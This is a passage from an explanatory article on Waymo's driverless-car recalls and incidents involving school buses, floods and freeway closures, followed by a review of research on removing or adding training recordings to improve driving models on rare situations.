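Waymo said its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, so a shortage of buses in the data is not an obvious explanation, although the particular arrangements that caused trouble may have been rare. Waymo's models may also have learned from recordings of human drivers passing stopped buses, but no public document indicates that they did. The Waymo filings do not describe how the company labels school buses, though former Tesla labellers described teams that worked on them.

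NHTSA asked for evidence that could separate some of these causes. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency requested video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. It also requested Waymo's criteria for letting remote staff send a car past a bus, and details of every relevant design change since March 2020. None of the 12 numbered requests was specifically for training data.

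### A wrong answer from remote staff

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary findings include one clear error by a person. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident that happened in Austin on 12 January, in clear weather and daylight.

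An empty Waymo car, travelling in the opposite direction to the bus, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo system sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Michigan replied "No", although the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The Waymo car drove on, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

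The agent's wrong reply is documented, but the NTSB has not determined the probable cause of this incident or the others in Austin. The preliminary account does not establish what the agent could see, whether the car would have remained stopped without a reply, or why the system needed the agent's input. Training on too few similar examples could have left the system uncertain about the signals, but so could a partly blocked view.

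In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, lists four conditions for remote help to work. The car has to know when to ask, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and give the right answer. In this incident the car asked, but the assistant's answer was wrong. Koopman points out that a car cannot be expected to catch such an error, since it asked because it was unsure.

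If a developer used its remote staff's answers as training labels, a wrong answer could also become a wrong label. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Waymo did this.

### Violations after the remedy

The November 2025 update did not end the violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the Austin district had counted 23 by late January, and a spokesperson said they had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The August software release cannot explain all nine if any happened before it, but the published total has no dates. The NTSB later added another Austin incident, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

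On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The website Bot Mutiny, in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), identifies the query as RQ26006 and reports from the filing that it covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

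Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Later changes may have worked, but the absence of citations does not prove that there were no violations. A citation requires somebody to record the violation and the authorities to act on it, and schools close for the summer.

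NHTSA's finding shows that the update did not eliminate the problem. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them happened after the remedy, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period after the update lasted almost a year. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update was complete and 30 in the ten months after it, 60% would have happened after the remedy, although the monthly rate fell from ten to three. If the fleet was also growing, the rate per mile would have fallen even more.

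The later incidents may also have had a different cause. Changing the rule about priority vehicles would not stop a car from moving off when a remote agent tells it the bus has no active signals.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the system had detected water that might be impassable but had proceeded at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

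The software therefore did not miss the water completely. It may have underestimated the depth, or it may have followed a rule that favoured slowing over stopping. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind. A planner trained on many shallow puddles and few deep floods could also behave this way. Waymo left the cause field blank in this filing too, so the public record contains no evidence for one explanation over the others.

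Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive, tightening its weather limits and changing its maps on the day of the incident. The map changes do not show that a faulty map caused the failure, because Waymo can also use maps to keep cars away from flood-prone roads. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

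These limits depend on forecasts, so they do not protect a car if flooding comes before a warning. This happened in Atlanta on 20 May, a month after Waymo imposed them. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that an empty car became stuck in floodwater during a storm before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before the company's other safeguards had taken effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

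One passenger's experience that day suggests the cars did not always respond to water in the same way. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, told the newspaper that her taxi got stuck three times. According to the AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), the car first pulled over into a flooded car park, later entered a flooded road at normal speed, and then chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. Remote staff had to reverse it out twice. If her account of the speed is right, the system either missed the water on that road or judged it harmless, unlike in San Antonio.

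Waymo suspended service in six cities after that week's storms (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November, when several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

### A pickup truck towed at an angle

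An earlier recall concerned an arrangement of vehicles that Waymo called exceptionally rare. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup's rearmost wheels turned to one side. The pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck, with part of it in the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision caused injuries.

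Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. The company's public account (Waymo, 2024) similarly attributes them to the persistent mismatch between the directions the two vehicles faced.

Such a mismatch could cause a model to make a wrong prediction because most vehicles move roughly along the line of their bodies. If a pickup travels at 10 metres per second with its body at 20 degrees to the road, a model that relies on this pattern would predict that it drifts sideways at 10 × sin 20°, or 3.4 metres per second. At that speed it would clear a lane in about a second, but the towed pickup never did. Waymo did not publish its software's prediction, so this is only one way the error could have arisen.

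A model could learn the pattern from thousands of correct recordings but miss the exception because its training data lacks the few recordings that show it. Hand-written equations of motion could also leave out the exception. The filing identifies prediction as the part that failed, but doesn't state whether a shortage of examples caused the failure.

The second collision illustrates a risk of fleets, which is that cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake when they encounter the same odd sight, even though two human drivers might respond differently. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

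### Barriers, closed lanes and police officers

Two other recalls show that the causes and situations vary. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) defines the recalled equipment by map version as well as software version, and Waymo updated both, so the map was at least part of what needed correcting. NHTSA (2025) describes a recall of 1,212 vehicles whose software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers.

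Freeway construction zones have caused more persistent trouble. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 after 13 cars entered such zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in a single day. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

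The first explanation concerns planning, while the second concerns perception and could involve too few examples. The remedy addressed both and increased support from remote staff. Waymo had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. On 5 November, three more of its cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, California. Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, the next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then halted freeway trips in its other markets.

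Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488. One recall again concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

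### Why failures gather in rare conditions

A model has few examples of a rare situation to learn from. A fleet that drives two million miles a week covers about 100 million miles a year, so if a situation arises once in 100 million miles, the fleet meets it about once a year. If the recording of that encounter is missing or shows a poor response, there are no other recordings of the same situation to make up for it.

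Developers also get fewer chances to notice and correct an error. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and the district counted the violations. Nobody monitors most unusual situations this way. If a car passes a fallen cable without incident when it should have stopped, its developer may never learn of the mistake.

Testing is also weak where encounters are few. Suppose a developer fixes a fault, and the car then handles n similar situations without failing. If its true failure rate is f and the situations are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible:

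$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 20 floods without a failure, f is about 14%, so the car could still fail in one flood in seven. Lowering f to 0.1% would take about 3,000 successful encounters. A fleet can encounter that many school buses, but hardly that many floods. Simulated floods help only if they resemble real ones.

Finally, rare conditions tend to occur together. Twenty uncommon features of a road scene can form 190 different pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so even a large dataset will lack many combinations of features it contains separately. Some combinations are also more common than chance would predict. If heavy rain occurs in 2% of miles and police direct traffic in 0.1%, the two would coincide in 0.002% of miles if they were independent. But rain causes crashes and power cuts, which bring out the police. A storm therefore produces several unfamiliar conditions at once, often for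 many cars.

### Koopman's argument about heavy-tailed events

Koopman argues that developers cannot solve this problem by collecting data until they have seen everything. He compares training data to a sample of a million lottery tickets. The sample will probably include many small prizes but no grand prize, even though the grand prize exists and matters most to the players. Severe crashes are like the grand prize because they are very rare per mile but account for most of the harm.

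His main claim is that driving has a heavy tail, his other name for the long tail, and that the combined risk of its rare events is too large to ignore. A simple model makes the consequence clear. Let λ<sub>i</sub> be the average number of times that situation i occurs per mile. If occurrences are independent, the chance that M miles of recordings contain no example of it is e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub>M</sup>. The car then meets situations missing from its data at this rate per mile:

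$$R(M) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, e^{-\lambda_i M}$$

The table compares two invented worlds in which a car meets an unusual situation equally often, once every 10,000 miles.

| Kinds of unusual situation | Each one occurs | Miles between unseen situations after 5 million miles of data | After 1 billion miles of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in 1 million miles | 1.5 million | Practically never |
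| 1 million | Once in 10 billion miles | 10,005 | 11,052 |

Collecting data nearly solves the problem in the first world, but even a billion miles barely helps in the second, because almost every unusual situation is still new. Real driving lies somewhere between the two. Koopman expects it to be heavy-tailed but does not measure how heavy the tail is.

How much the tail matters depends on how well a model generalises. A car that has learned to stop for any large object in its lane does not need a separate example of every sofa and mattress that might fall off a lorry. Koopman counters that small differences in context can change what the car should do. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the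 worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which are common in training data.

Extra training may not correct a known failure either. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He suggests that bad behaviour may be hard to remove from an end-to-end model because engineers cannot easily tell which data would change it, but he calls this speculation. Waymo's recall filing on school buses gives a different explanation, a conflict between a priority feature and a prediction.

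Part of his argument is too broad for diagnosing an incident. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and says that, unless equipment is defective, every mistake by a driverless car is by definition an edge case. He therefore attributes every other failure to too little training before anyone has investigated. That explanation does not fit the wrong reply in Austin, where a person made the mistake, or a planning rule with the wrong priority, which engineers could correct without new recordings.

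Koopman judges driverless cars by whether the remaining risk is acceptable, not by whether they can handle every rare event alone. He thinks driverless taxis will need remote staff for a long time. A storm or power cut can leave many cars needing help at once, so he urges companies to plan for such surges. Semafor reported that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of San Francisco's streets during a power cut in 2025.

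### The overall safety record

Waymo's record in ordinary service appears much better than one might expect from the recalls. Potter reports that Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes an analysis of federal data which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

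Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes (94%) recorded in California in 2026 by 19 November. Waymo has by far the largest robotaxi service, and the count does not adjust for miles driven or fault, so it does not show that Waymo's vehicles are more likely to crash than other companies'.

None of these figures separates crashes by weather, light or type of road. The overall crash rate can be low even if the rate in a rare condition is high, and benchmark averages have the same limitation. Comparing conditions would require crash counts and miles driven in each one, for both Waymo and human drivers on similar roads.

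Suspending service complicates the comparison further. When Waymo stops driving during a flood, it prevents crashes, but it also collects little data on how well its cars handle floods. If the human figures include driving in storms during which Waymo suspended service, part of Waymo's advantage comes from avoiding those conditions.

Crash statistics also miss many of the failures behind the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour or the closed freeway lanes. A car that passes a bus while a child is crossing does not raise the crash rate if it misses the child. Waymo says it is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and its safety board considered how often people pass buses illegally. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in the January incident in Austin, but one incident cannot show how often either Waymo's cars or human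 drivers pass buses illegally.

Even a single crash can be hard to compare with human driving. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its model. This comparison starts when the child appears, so it doesn't cover the choice of speed beforehand. A cautious driver might have approached a school more slowly at drop-off time, and NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at those times.

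## Experiments that remove or add training recordings

Waymo's recall filings do not show whether its cars learned from wrong examples or had too few right ones. A developer would delete recordings in the first case and add them in the second. Researchers can test both remedies by changing the training data, retraining the model and measuring the difference. In recent experiments, both raised average scores, but each also worsened results in some situations.

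### Estimating the effect of one recording

Retraining a model without each of 200,000 recordings in turn would take 200,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect of each recording from a single trained model, by calculating how a result would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply them to robots and start from the standard formula:

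$$\text{influence of } z \text{ on } f = -\nabla f(\hat{z})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

- z is the training example, and ℓ(z) is the model's loss on it. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) lists how fast that loss changes with each parameter.
- ẑ is a test example, and f(ẑ) is the result of interest, such as the loss on that test example. ∇f(ẑ) is its gradient.
- H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average training loss. Where the curvature is high, the other examples hold a parameter in place, so extra weight on z moves it only a little. The inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this.
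- The symbol ⊤ means that the two lists are multiplied term by term and added up.

If f is a loss, a positive influence means that the training example does harm.

Suppose a model trained on the road-worker clips has one parameter θ, the speed at which it approaches the worker, and the loss on a clip with recorded speed y is ½(θ − y)². With 160 drivers at 0 m/s and 40 at 10 m/s, training gives θ = 2, and the loss has a curvature of 1. The correct speed in the test clip is 0 m/s, so f is ½θ² = 2 and its gradient is 2.

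For one of the wrong clips, the gradient is 2 − 10 = −8, and the influence is −2 × 1 × (−8) = 16. Removing one clip of 200 reduces its weight by 1/200, so the formula predicts that the test loss will fall by 16/200 = 0.08. Retraining on the other 199 clips gives a speed of 1.96 m/s and lowers the test loss by 0.0796, almost exactly as predicted. A correct clip has an influence of −4, so removing it would raise the test loss by about 0.02.

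The estimate is much less accurate for a large group of clips. For all 40 wrong clips, it predicts that the test loss will fall by 40 × 0.08 = 3.2, from 2 to −1.2, which is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative. The loss actually falls by 2, to 0.

The influence estimate also depends on the test clip showing correct driving. If the driver in the test clip went past the worker at 10 m/s, ∇f becomes −8 and the influence of a wrong training clip becomes −64, which makes that clip look helpful.

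### Why the estimate can fail for large networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large networks rarely meet these conditions. Their loss is nearly flat in many directions. Inverting H divides by the curvature, so a small gradient error along a flat direction becomes a large error in the estimate.

H is also too big to compute, because it would have 100 trillion entries for a network with 10 million parameters. So in PAD, their method of valuing each driving recording, Xu and colleagues used only the parameters in the part of the network that produces the path. They compressed each gradient to 2,048 numbers with a random projection, and replaced H with a simpler matrix built from the gradients of 2,000 to 4,000 real examples. They also added a small constant so that no direction counted as completely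 flat.

Memorisation can also make influence estimates misleading. If a network has memorised a wrong label, it has almost no loss on that example, so the gradient is close to zero. The estimated influence may then be small even though retraining without the example would change the model's answer.

In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions could find known errors in training data. They trained small networks to control six simulated systems, including a drone, a building's heating and cooling, and a chemical reactor, and made 5% to 20% of the demonstrations faulty. They measured how often the functions ranked a faulty demonstration above a sound one. Guessing would score 50%. With 10% of demonstrations faulty, standard influence functions scored 50% for the building and 33% for the reactor. A version adapted to safety limits and to the way errors build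 up over time scored 92% and 73%.

The adapted version beat the standard one in 18 of 24 comparisons, but each result averages only three training runs, and some of the drone results had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Li and colleagues also found the method less consistent when 15% or 20% of the demonstrations were faulty. These failures occurred in networks with two layers of 64 units, which are far smaller than any that drives a car.

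### Removing driving recordings by estimated value

Xu and colleagues applied PAD to 208,413 synthetic recordings produced by two kinds of software driver. Every model also trained on a full set of real recordings, so the study does not show what would happen if a developer removed real drivers' mistakes.

The valuation began with a model trained only on real data. It planned a path in each of 4,000 other real scenes, and the second version of NAVSIM's score rated the plans. The researchers then calculated a value for each synthetic recording i:

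$$\text{value}_i = \sum_j A_j\, g_{ij}$$

Here g<sub>ij</sub> is the estimated fall in imitation loss on scene j if recording i gets more weight. A<sub>j</sub> is how many standard deviations the model's score in scene j is above or below its average.

A recording therefore gains value if it helps the model imitate the driver in scenes the model already handles well, and loses value if it helps in scenes the model handles badly, where A<sub>j</sub> is negative. If A<sub>j</sub> is −2 and the recording would cut the loss by 0.1, its value drops by 0.2. The formula could lower the value of the recordings the model needs to learn to handle a rare situation.

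To test the ranking, the researchers sorted the synthetic recordings into five groups of about 41,700 each. They removed one group at a time and retrained DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model that plans from camera images. When trained with all five groups, the model scored 84.31 out of 100.

| Group removed | Change in overall score | 95% interval | Change in comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | +0.70 | +0.24 to +1.16 | +4.84 |
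| Second lowest | +1.41 | +0.97 to +1.85 | +4.47 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.52 to +0.42 | +0.53 |
| Second highest | −0.40 | −0.86 to +0.07 | −5.72 |
| Highest value | −1.30 | −1.76 to −0.86 | −14.95 |

The estimates correctly predicted the direction of the effect for the lowest-valued and highest-valued groups. They predicted its size less reliably, since the second-lowest group did twice as much harm as the lowest. Xu and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.9 between value and the effect of removal, with a p-value of 0.037. But with only five groups, their exact two-sided test gives 0.083, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

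Much of the change came from comfort scores, but safety improved too. Removing the second-lowest group raised the collision-avoidance score from 97.65 to 98.43, so the points lost to collisions fell by a third. Progress along the route fell by 0.82 points.

### Keeping a quarter of the synthetic data

In a second experiment, the researchers trained DiffusionDrive on the real data plus the most valuable quarter of the synthetic recordings. They tested it on NavTest, a general set of scenes, and NavHard, a harder set.

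| Training data | NavTest | NavHard |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 84.8 | 27.9 |
| Real and all synthetic | 85.5 | 31.3 |
| Real and a random quarter | 85.7 | 29.2 |
| Real and PAD's quarter | 88.3 | 32.9 |

A rival selection method, AutoScale, has a reported NavHard score of 33.5, though Xu and colleagues could not rerun it under the same conditions.

The random quarter is the fairest comparison for PAD because it contains the same number of recordings. PAD's 2.6-point lead on NavTest came mostly from comfort (87.9 against 79.0) and from staying in the drivable area. Collision avoidance scores were almost the same (98.3 against 98.1).

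PAD's lead over the real-only model is harder to interpret. The real-only model scored 87.6 for progress, while PAD scored 96.6. All the NavTest progress scores are either near 87, like the human drivers' score, or between 95 and 97, which might mean that the researchers did not score every model in the same way.

PAD also reduced the share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive did worse than the model trained only on real data, from 32.2% with the whole synthetic pool to 11.6% with PAD's quarter of it.

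### What the harmful recordings had in common

Xu and colleagues showed how models trained on the whole pool failed. On one curved road, DiffusionDrive scored 87.5 when trained only on real data, zero with all the synthetic data added, and 100 with only the quarter selected by PAD added. The paper does not describe the low-value recordings, so it is unclear whether they showed bad driving, unrealistic images or ordinary scenes that the model had already learned.

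The strongest clue is that a recording's harm depended on the model. The researchers also ranked the same recordings by value for two other planners, LTF and MeanFuser, which generate paths by different methods. The correlations between the planners' rankings were only 0.03 to 0.11. When the top quarters for any two planners were combined, about 15% of the recordings appeared in both, compared with about 14% expected for two random quarters.

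A recording of a driver running a red light should harm any model that copies it. If such mistakes had made up most of the low-value groups, the three rankings should have agreed much more closely. PAD therefore seems to have found mainly recordings that suited one model and not another, although noise in the estimates could also have lowered the agreement.

Removing low-value recordings also hurt performance in some scenes that had depended on them. When the researchers removed either of the two lowest-value groups, the overall score rose, but the scores of 310 to 418 individual scenes fell by more than 50 points. Removing the most valuable group caused 411 such drops. Retraining alone would probably cause some of these drops, but the researchers did not report a repeat run that would show how many.

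### When imitation loss and performance disagree

PAD estimates changes in imitation loss, but Agia and colleagues point out that this loss does not always reflect how well a model performs when it controls a machine. A robot may copy nearly every movement closely and still fail at the moment that determines whether it completes the task, like the car in CARLA that never set off from a red light.

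They therefore replaced the test loss with the results of the robot's attempts at the task. The robot tries the task 25 times, or 100 times in simulation, and each attempt scores +1 for success or −1 for failure. Influence functions estimate which demonstrations made the robot's actions in each attempt more likely. A demonstration gains credit for the successes it contributed to and loses credit for the failures.

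In one experiment, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. The training data contained two demonstrations of sliding the bin for every one of lifting it into place. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. In every trial, the arm tried to slide the bin instead of using the less common lift, and failed.

When trained on demonstrations chosen with CUPID, the arm succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Two methods that filtered by apparent quality did not solve the problem. The robot needed to lift, which was the rarer strategy, but lifting movements varied more between demonstrations, so these methods rated them as worse and the arm kept sliding.

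In another experiment, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if a second book lay on top, vertically. A white background appeared more often with horizontal pulls, and the arm learned to rely on the background. The arm succeeded in 44% of trials before CUPID reduced the number of misleading demonstrations, and in 84% afterwards. No single demonstration was wrong, so checking them one by one would not have identified any to remove.

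These percentages come from 25 trials each. The benefit also varied by task. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse, while on another, 15% of the data was enough for the best performance.

Ranking recordings one at a time can also produce a selection with little variety. If 50 near-identical clips each have a high value, the top 50 may contain nothing else. *TUCO* extends CUPID by favouring demonstrations whose effects differ from those of the demonstrations already chosen. On three real robot tasks, training on the simulated demonstrations it selected beat training on all of them by 35 to 80 percentage points.

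### Adding rare scenes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, tested adding training recordings rather than removing them. Dashcams record many rare events, but usually only through the windscreen, while driving models are designed for video from several cameras. The researchers' system estimates the car's movement from the dashcam video and then generates the missing side and rear views.

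They used the results to train Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a path from camera images and text. The model then drove through simulated rare events in which its actions changed what it saw next. The table shows the simulator's own score, where higher is better.

| Extra training data | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% |
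| Random trajectories and rare scenes, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random trajectories and rare scenes, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| As above with real views, plus Waymo's rare scenes | 0.736 | 5.6% |
| As above with generated views, plus Waymo's rare scenes | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the random trajectories, which were not chosen for rarity. Rare scenes added a smaller gain. The table doesn't include a model trained on an equal amount of extra ordinary driving, so part of that smaller gain may come simply from having more data.

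The small number of events further limits the conclusions. Liu and colleagues write that they used 53 events, but the collision rates fit a total of 18, since 11.1% is two in 18 and 5.6% is one in 18. If there were 18 events, the rare scenes prevented collisions in two of them.

The last two rows add the dataset of rare scenes that Waymo's researchers picked from the company's driving logs. With generated views, adding it improved the scores for uncommon vehicles (0.717 to 0.765), cyclists (0.662 to 0.689) and roadworks (0.935 to 0.950). But at complex intersections, the score fell from 0.747 to 0.699 and the collision rate rose from zero to 12.5%.

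Liu and colleagues explain that scenes in which people direct traffic or cones mark the route dominated the other rare data but are relatively few in Waymo's dataset. Adding Waymo's data therefore reduced the share of the training data that showed such scenes. This explanation is plausible, although the collision rate at intersections may be based on a single event.

Dashcam footage also carries a risk that the experiment did not examine. People often save and share a video because somebody drove badly, and sometimes the bad driver is the one with the camera. A developer who adds such recordings to cover rare situations may also be adding demonstrations of bad driving.

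### Training on the worst-predicted samples

Developers can also search the data they already have for examples a model needs. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, tried this with about 500 hours of video that pedestrians filmed while walking through 30 cities. Their model learned to plan the next five seconds of the walker's path and later guided a small mobile robot, so the results apply to cars only by analogy.

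The researchers looked for two kinds of sample in a set of 287,820. Rare samples were the 5% with the most unusual combinations of objects, positions and movements. Hard samples were the ones where the planned path lay furthest from the recorded one, about 4.9% of the set.

The hard samples and the rare samples were mostly different. Xia and colleagues report that 24% of the hard samples were rare and 14% of the rare samples were hard. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so these figures should almost match, and one of them is probably wrong. By either figure, the model handled most rare samples without great difficulty, and most of its worst errors came in fairly common situations.

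The researchers then trained the model further on hard samples, random samples or both. They did not test training on the rare samples. The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths.

| Further training | All test samples | Hard test samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 | 0.286 |
| Random samples | 0.091 | 0.277 |
| Hard samples | 0.121 | 0.230 |
| Hard and random samples | 0.093 | 0.217 |

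Training on hard samples alone reduced the error on hard cases by 20% but raised the overall error by 29%. Mixing in random samples removed nearly all of the overall increase and gave the lowest error on hard cases. A developer who adds rare or difficult scenes therefore needs to keep training on ordinary ones.

The test did not measure whether the robot drove better, and a model could score higher by learning mistakes in the data. Software had estimated the walkers' paths from the video, so a sample could be hard because the model planned badly or because the estimated path was wrong. If the software made the same error in similar scenes, training on hard samples would teach the model to reproduce that error and would improve its score on hard test samples.

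### Why the two remedies conflict

Developers often start with the examples that have the highest loss, whether they plan to remove data or repeat it. They delete these examples if they think they are mistakes and repeat them if they think they are difficult cases, but loss alone is not enough to tell which they are.

A training set might contain ten clips in which a scooter falls into the road. In eight, the driver correctly steers around it. The other two are wrongly labelled with a path that continues straight ahead. Which group has the higher loss depends on what the model has already learned.

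| What the model predicts | Loss on the 8 correct clips | Loss on the 2 wrong clips | Effect of deleting high-loss clips | Effect of weighting each clip by its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of steering around | 0.22 | 1.61 | Removes the wrong clips | Wrong share rises from 20% to 64% |
| 10% chance of steering around | 2.30 | 0.11 | Removes the correct clips | Wrong share falls from 20% to 1% |

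In the first row, the model has recognised the situation, so the clips that show wrong driving stand out. Deleting them helps, while giving them more weight teaches the model the mistake. In the second row, the model still treats the scene like ordinary driving, where going straight is normal, so the clips that show correct driving stand out. If a developer deletes those, only the clips that show wrong driving remain.

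A single dataset therefore contains both high-loss clips of situations the model has already learned, which are better deleted, and high-loss clips of situations it has not learned, which are better repeated. Applying one rule to all of them will make the model perform worse in some situations.

### Telling hard examples from wrong ones

Human review is the most direct check, because a person can see that a label is false or that a driver broke the law. Its main limit is time. Reviewing the 208,413 recordings in the *PAD* experiment at one minute each would take about 3,500 hours, so a developer has to choose which clips people see.

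People are also better at spotting mistakes than at predicting what will help a model. In five sets of simulated robot tests, Agia and colleagues compared their methods for selecting demonstrations with selection based on existing human ratings. A version of CUPID that also considered consistency did better than the human ratings in three of the five. Reviewers should therefore answer narrow questions, such as whether the light was red, and experiments should test whether a correct clip helps the model.

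Comparing similar scenes takes less computation than retraining the model with recordings removed or added. If 15 clips show the same situation and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only 0.4% of the time. With three clips, that rises to 10%. A single clip has nothing to be compared with, and this is the case Feldman's argument for memorising one-off examples is based on.

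Comparing more clips makes the result less reliable when most drivers are wrong. If each clip has an 80% chance of showing an error, as in the invented night-time example, the majority of 15 clips will be wrong 99.6% of the time. The comparison can also flag good behaviour, as with the robot arm and the bin, where the minority strategy was correct and more robust. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to review a clip, but not to delete it automatically.

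Simulation can settle some of these disagreements. A developer can rebuild the scooter scene in a simulator and try both paths. If going straight hits the scooter and steering onto the verge harms nobody, the driver in the unusual recording made the right choice. This works even for a single clip, because it compares the consequences of each path rather than how many drivers took it.

But the simulation has to contain the hazard, and a pedestrian missing from the labels may also be missing from the simulation. Methods such as CUPID also need at least one drive in which the failure occurs. If a car fails once in 1,000 attempts, 100 simulated drives have about a 10% chance of including a failure, so developers have to start the drives in the situation they are concerned about.

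Reinforcement learning with a safety reward goes further, because the model no longer has to copy the recorded path. The PAD, CUPID and OpenLongTail studies trained their models by imitation and did not test this approach.

The wrong reward can reinforce a bad habit, however. Suppose driving past a road worker's stop sign earns 0.01 points for the time saved, but once in 1,000 times causes a crash that loses 1 point. The average reward for going is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, compared with zero for stopping, so training would strengthen the habit. A penalty of 0.1 for ignoring the sign would make stopping score higher, but only if the simulator can recognise the sign and somebody has included the rule.
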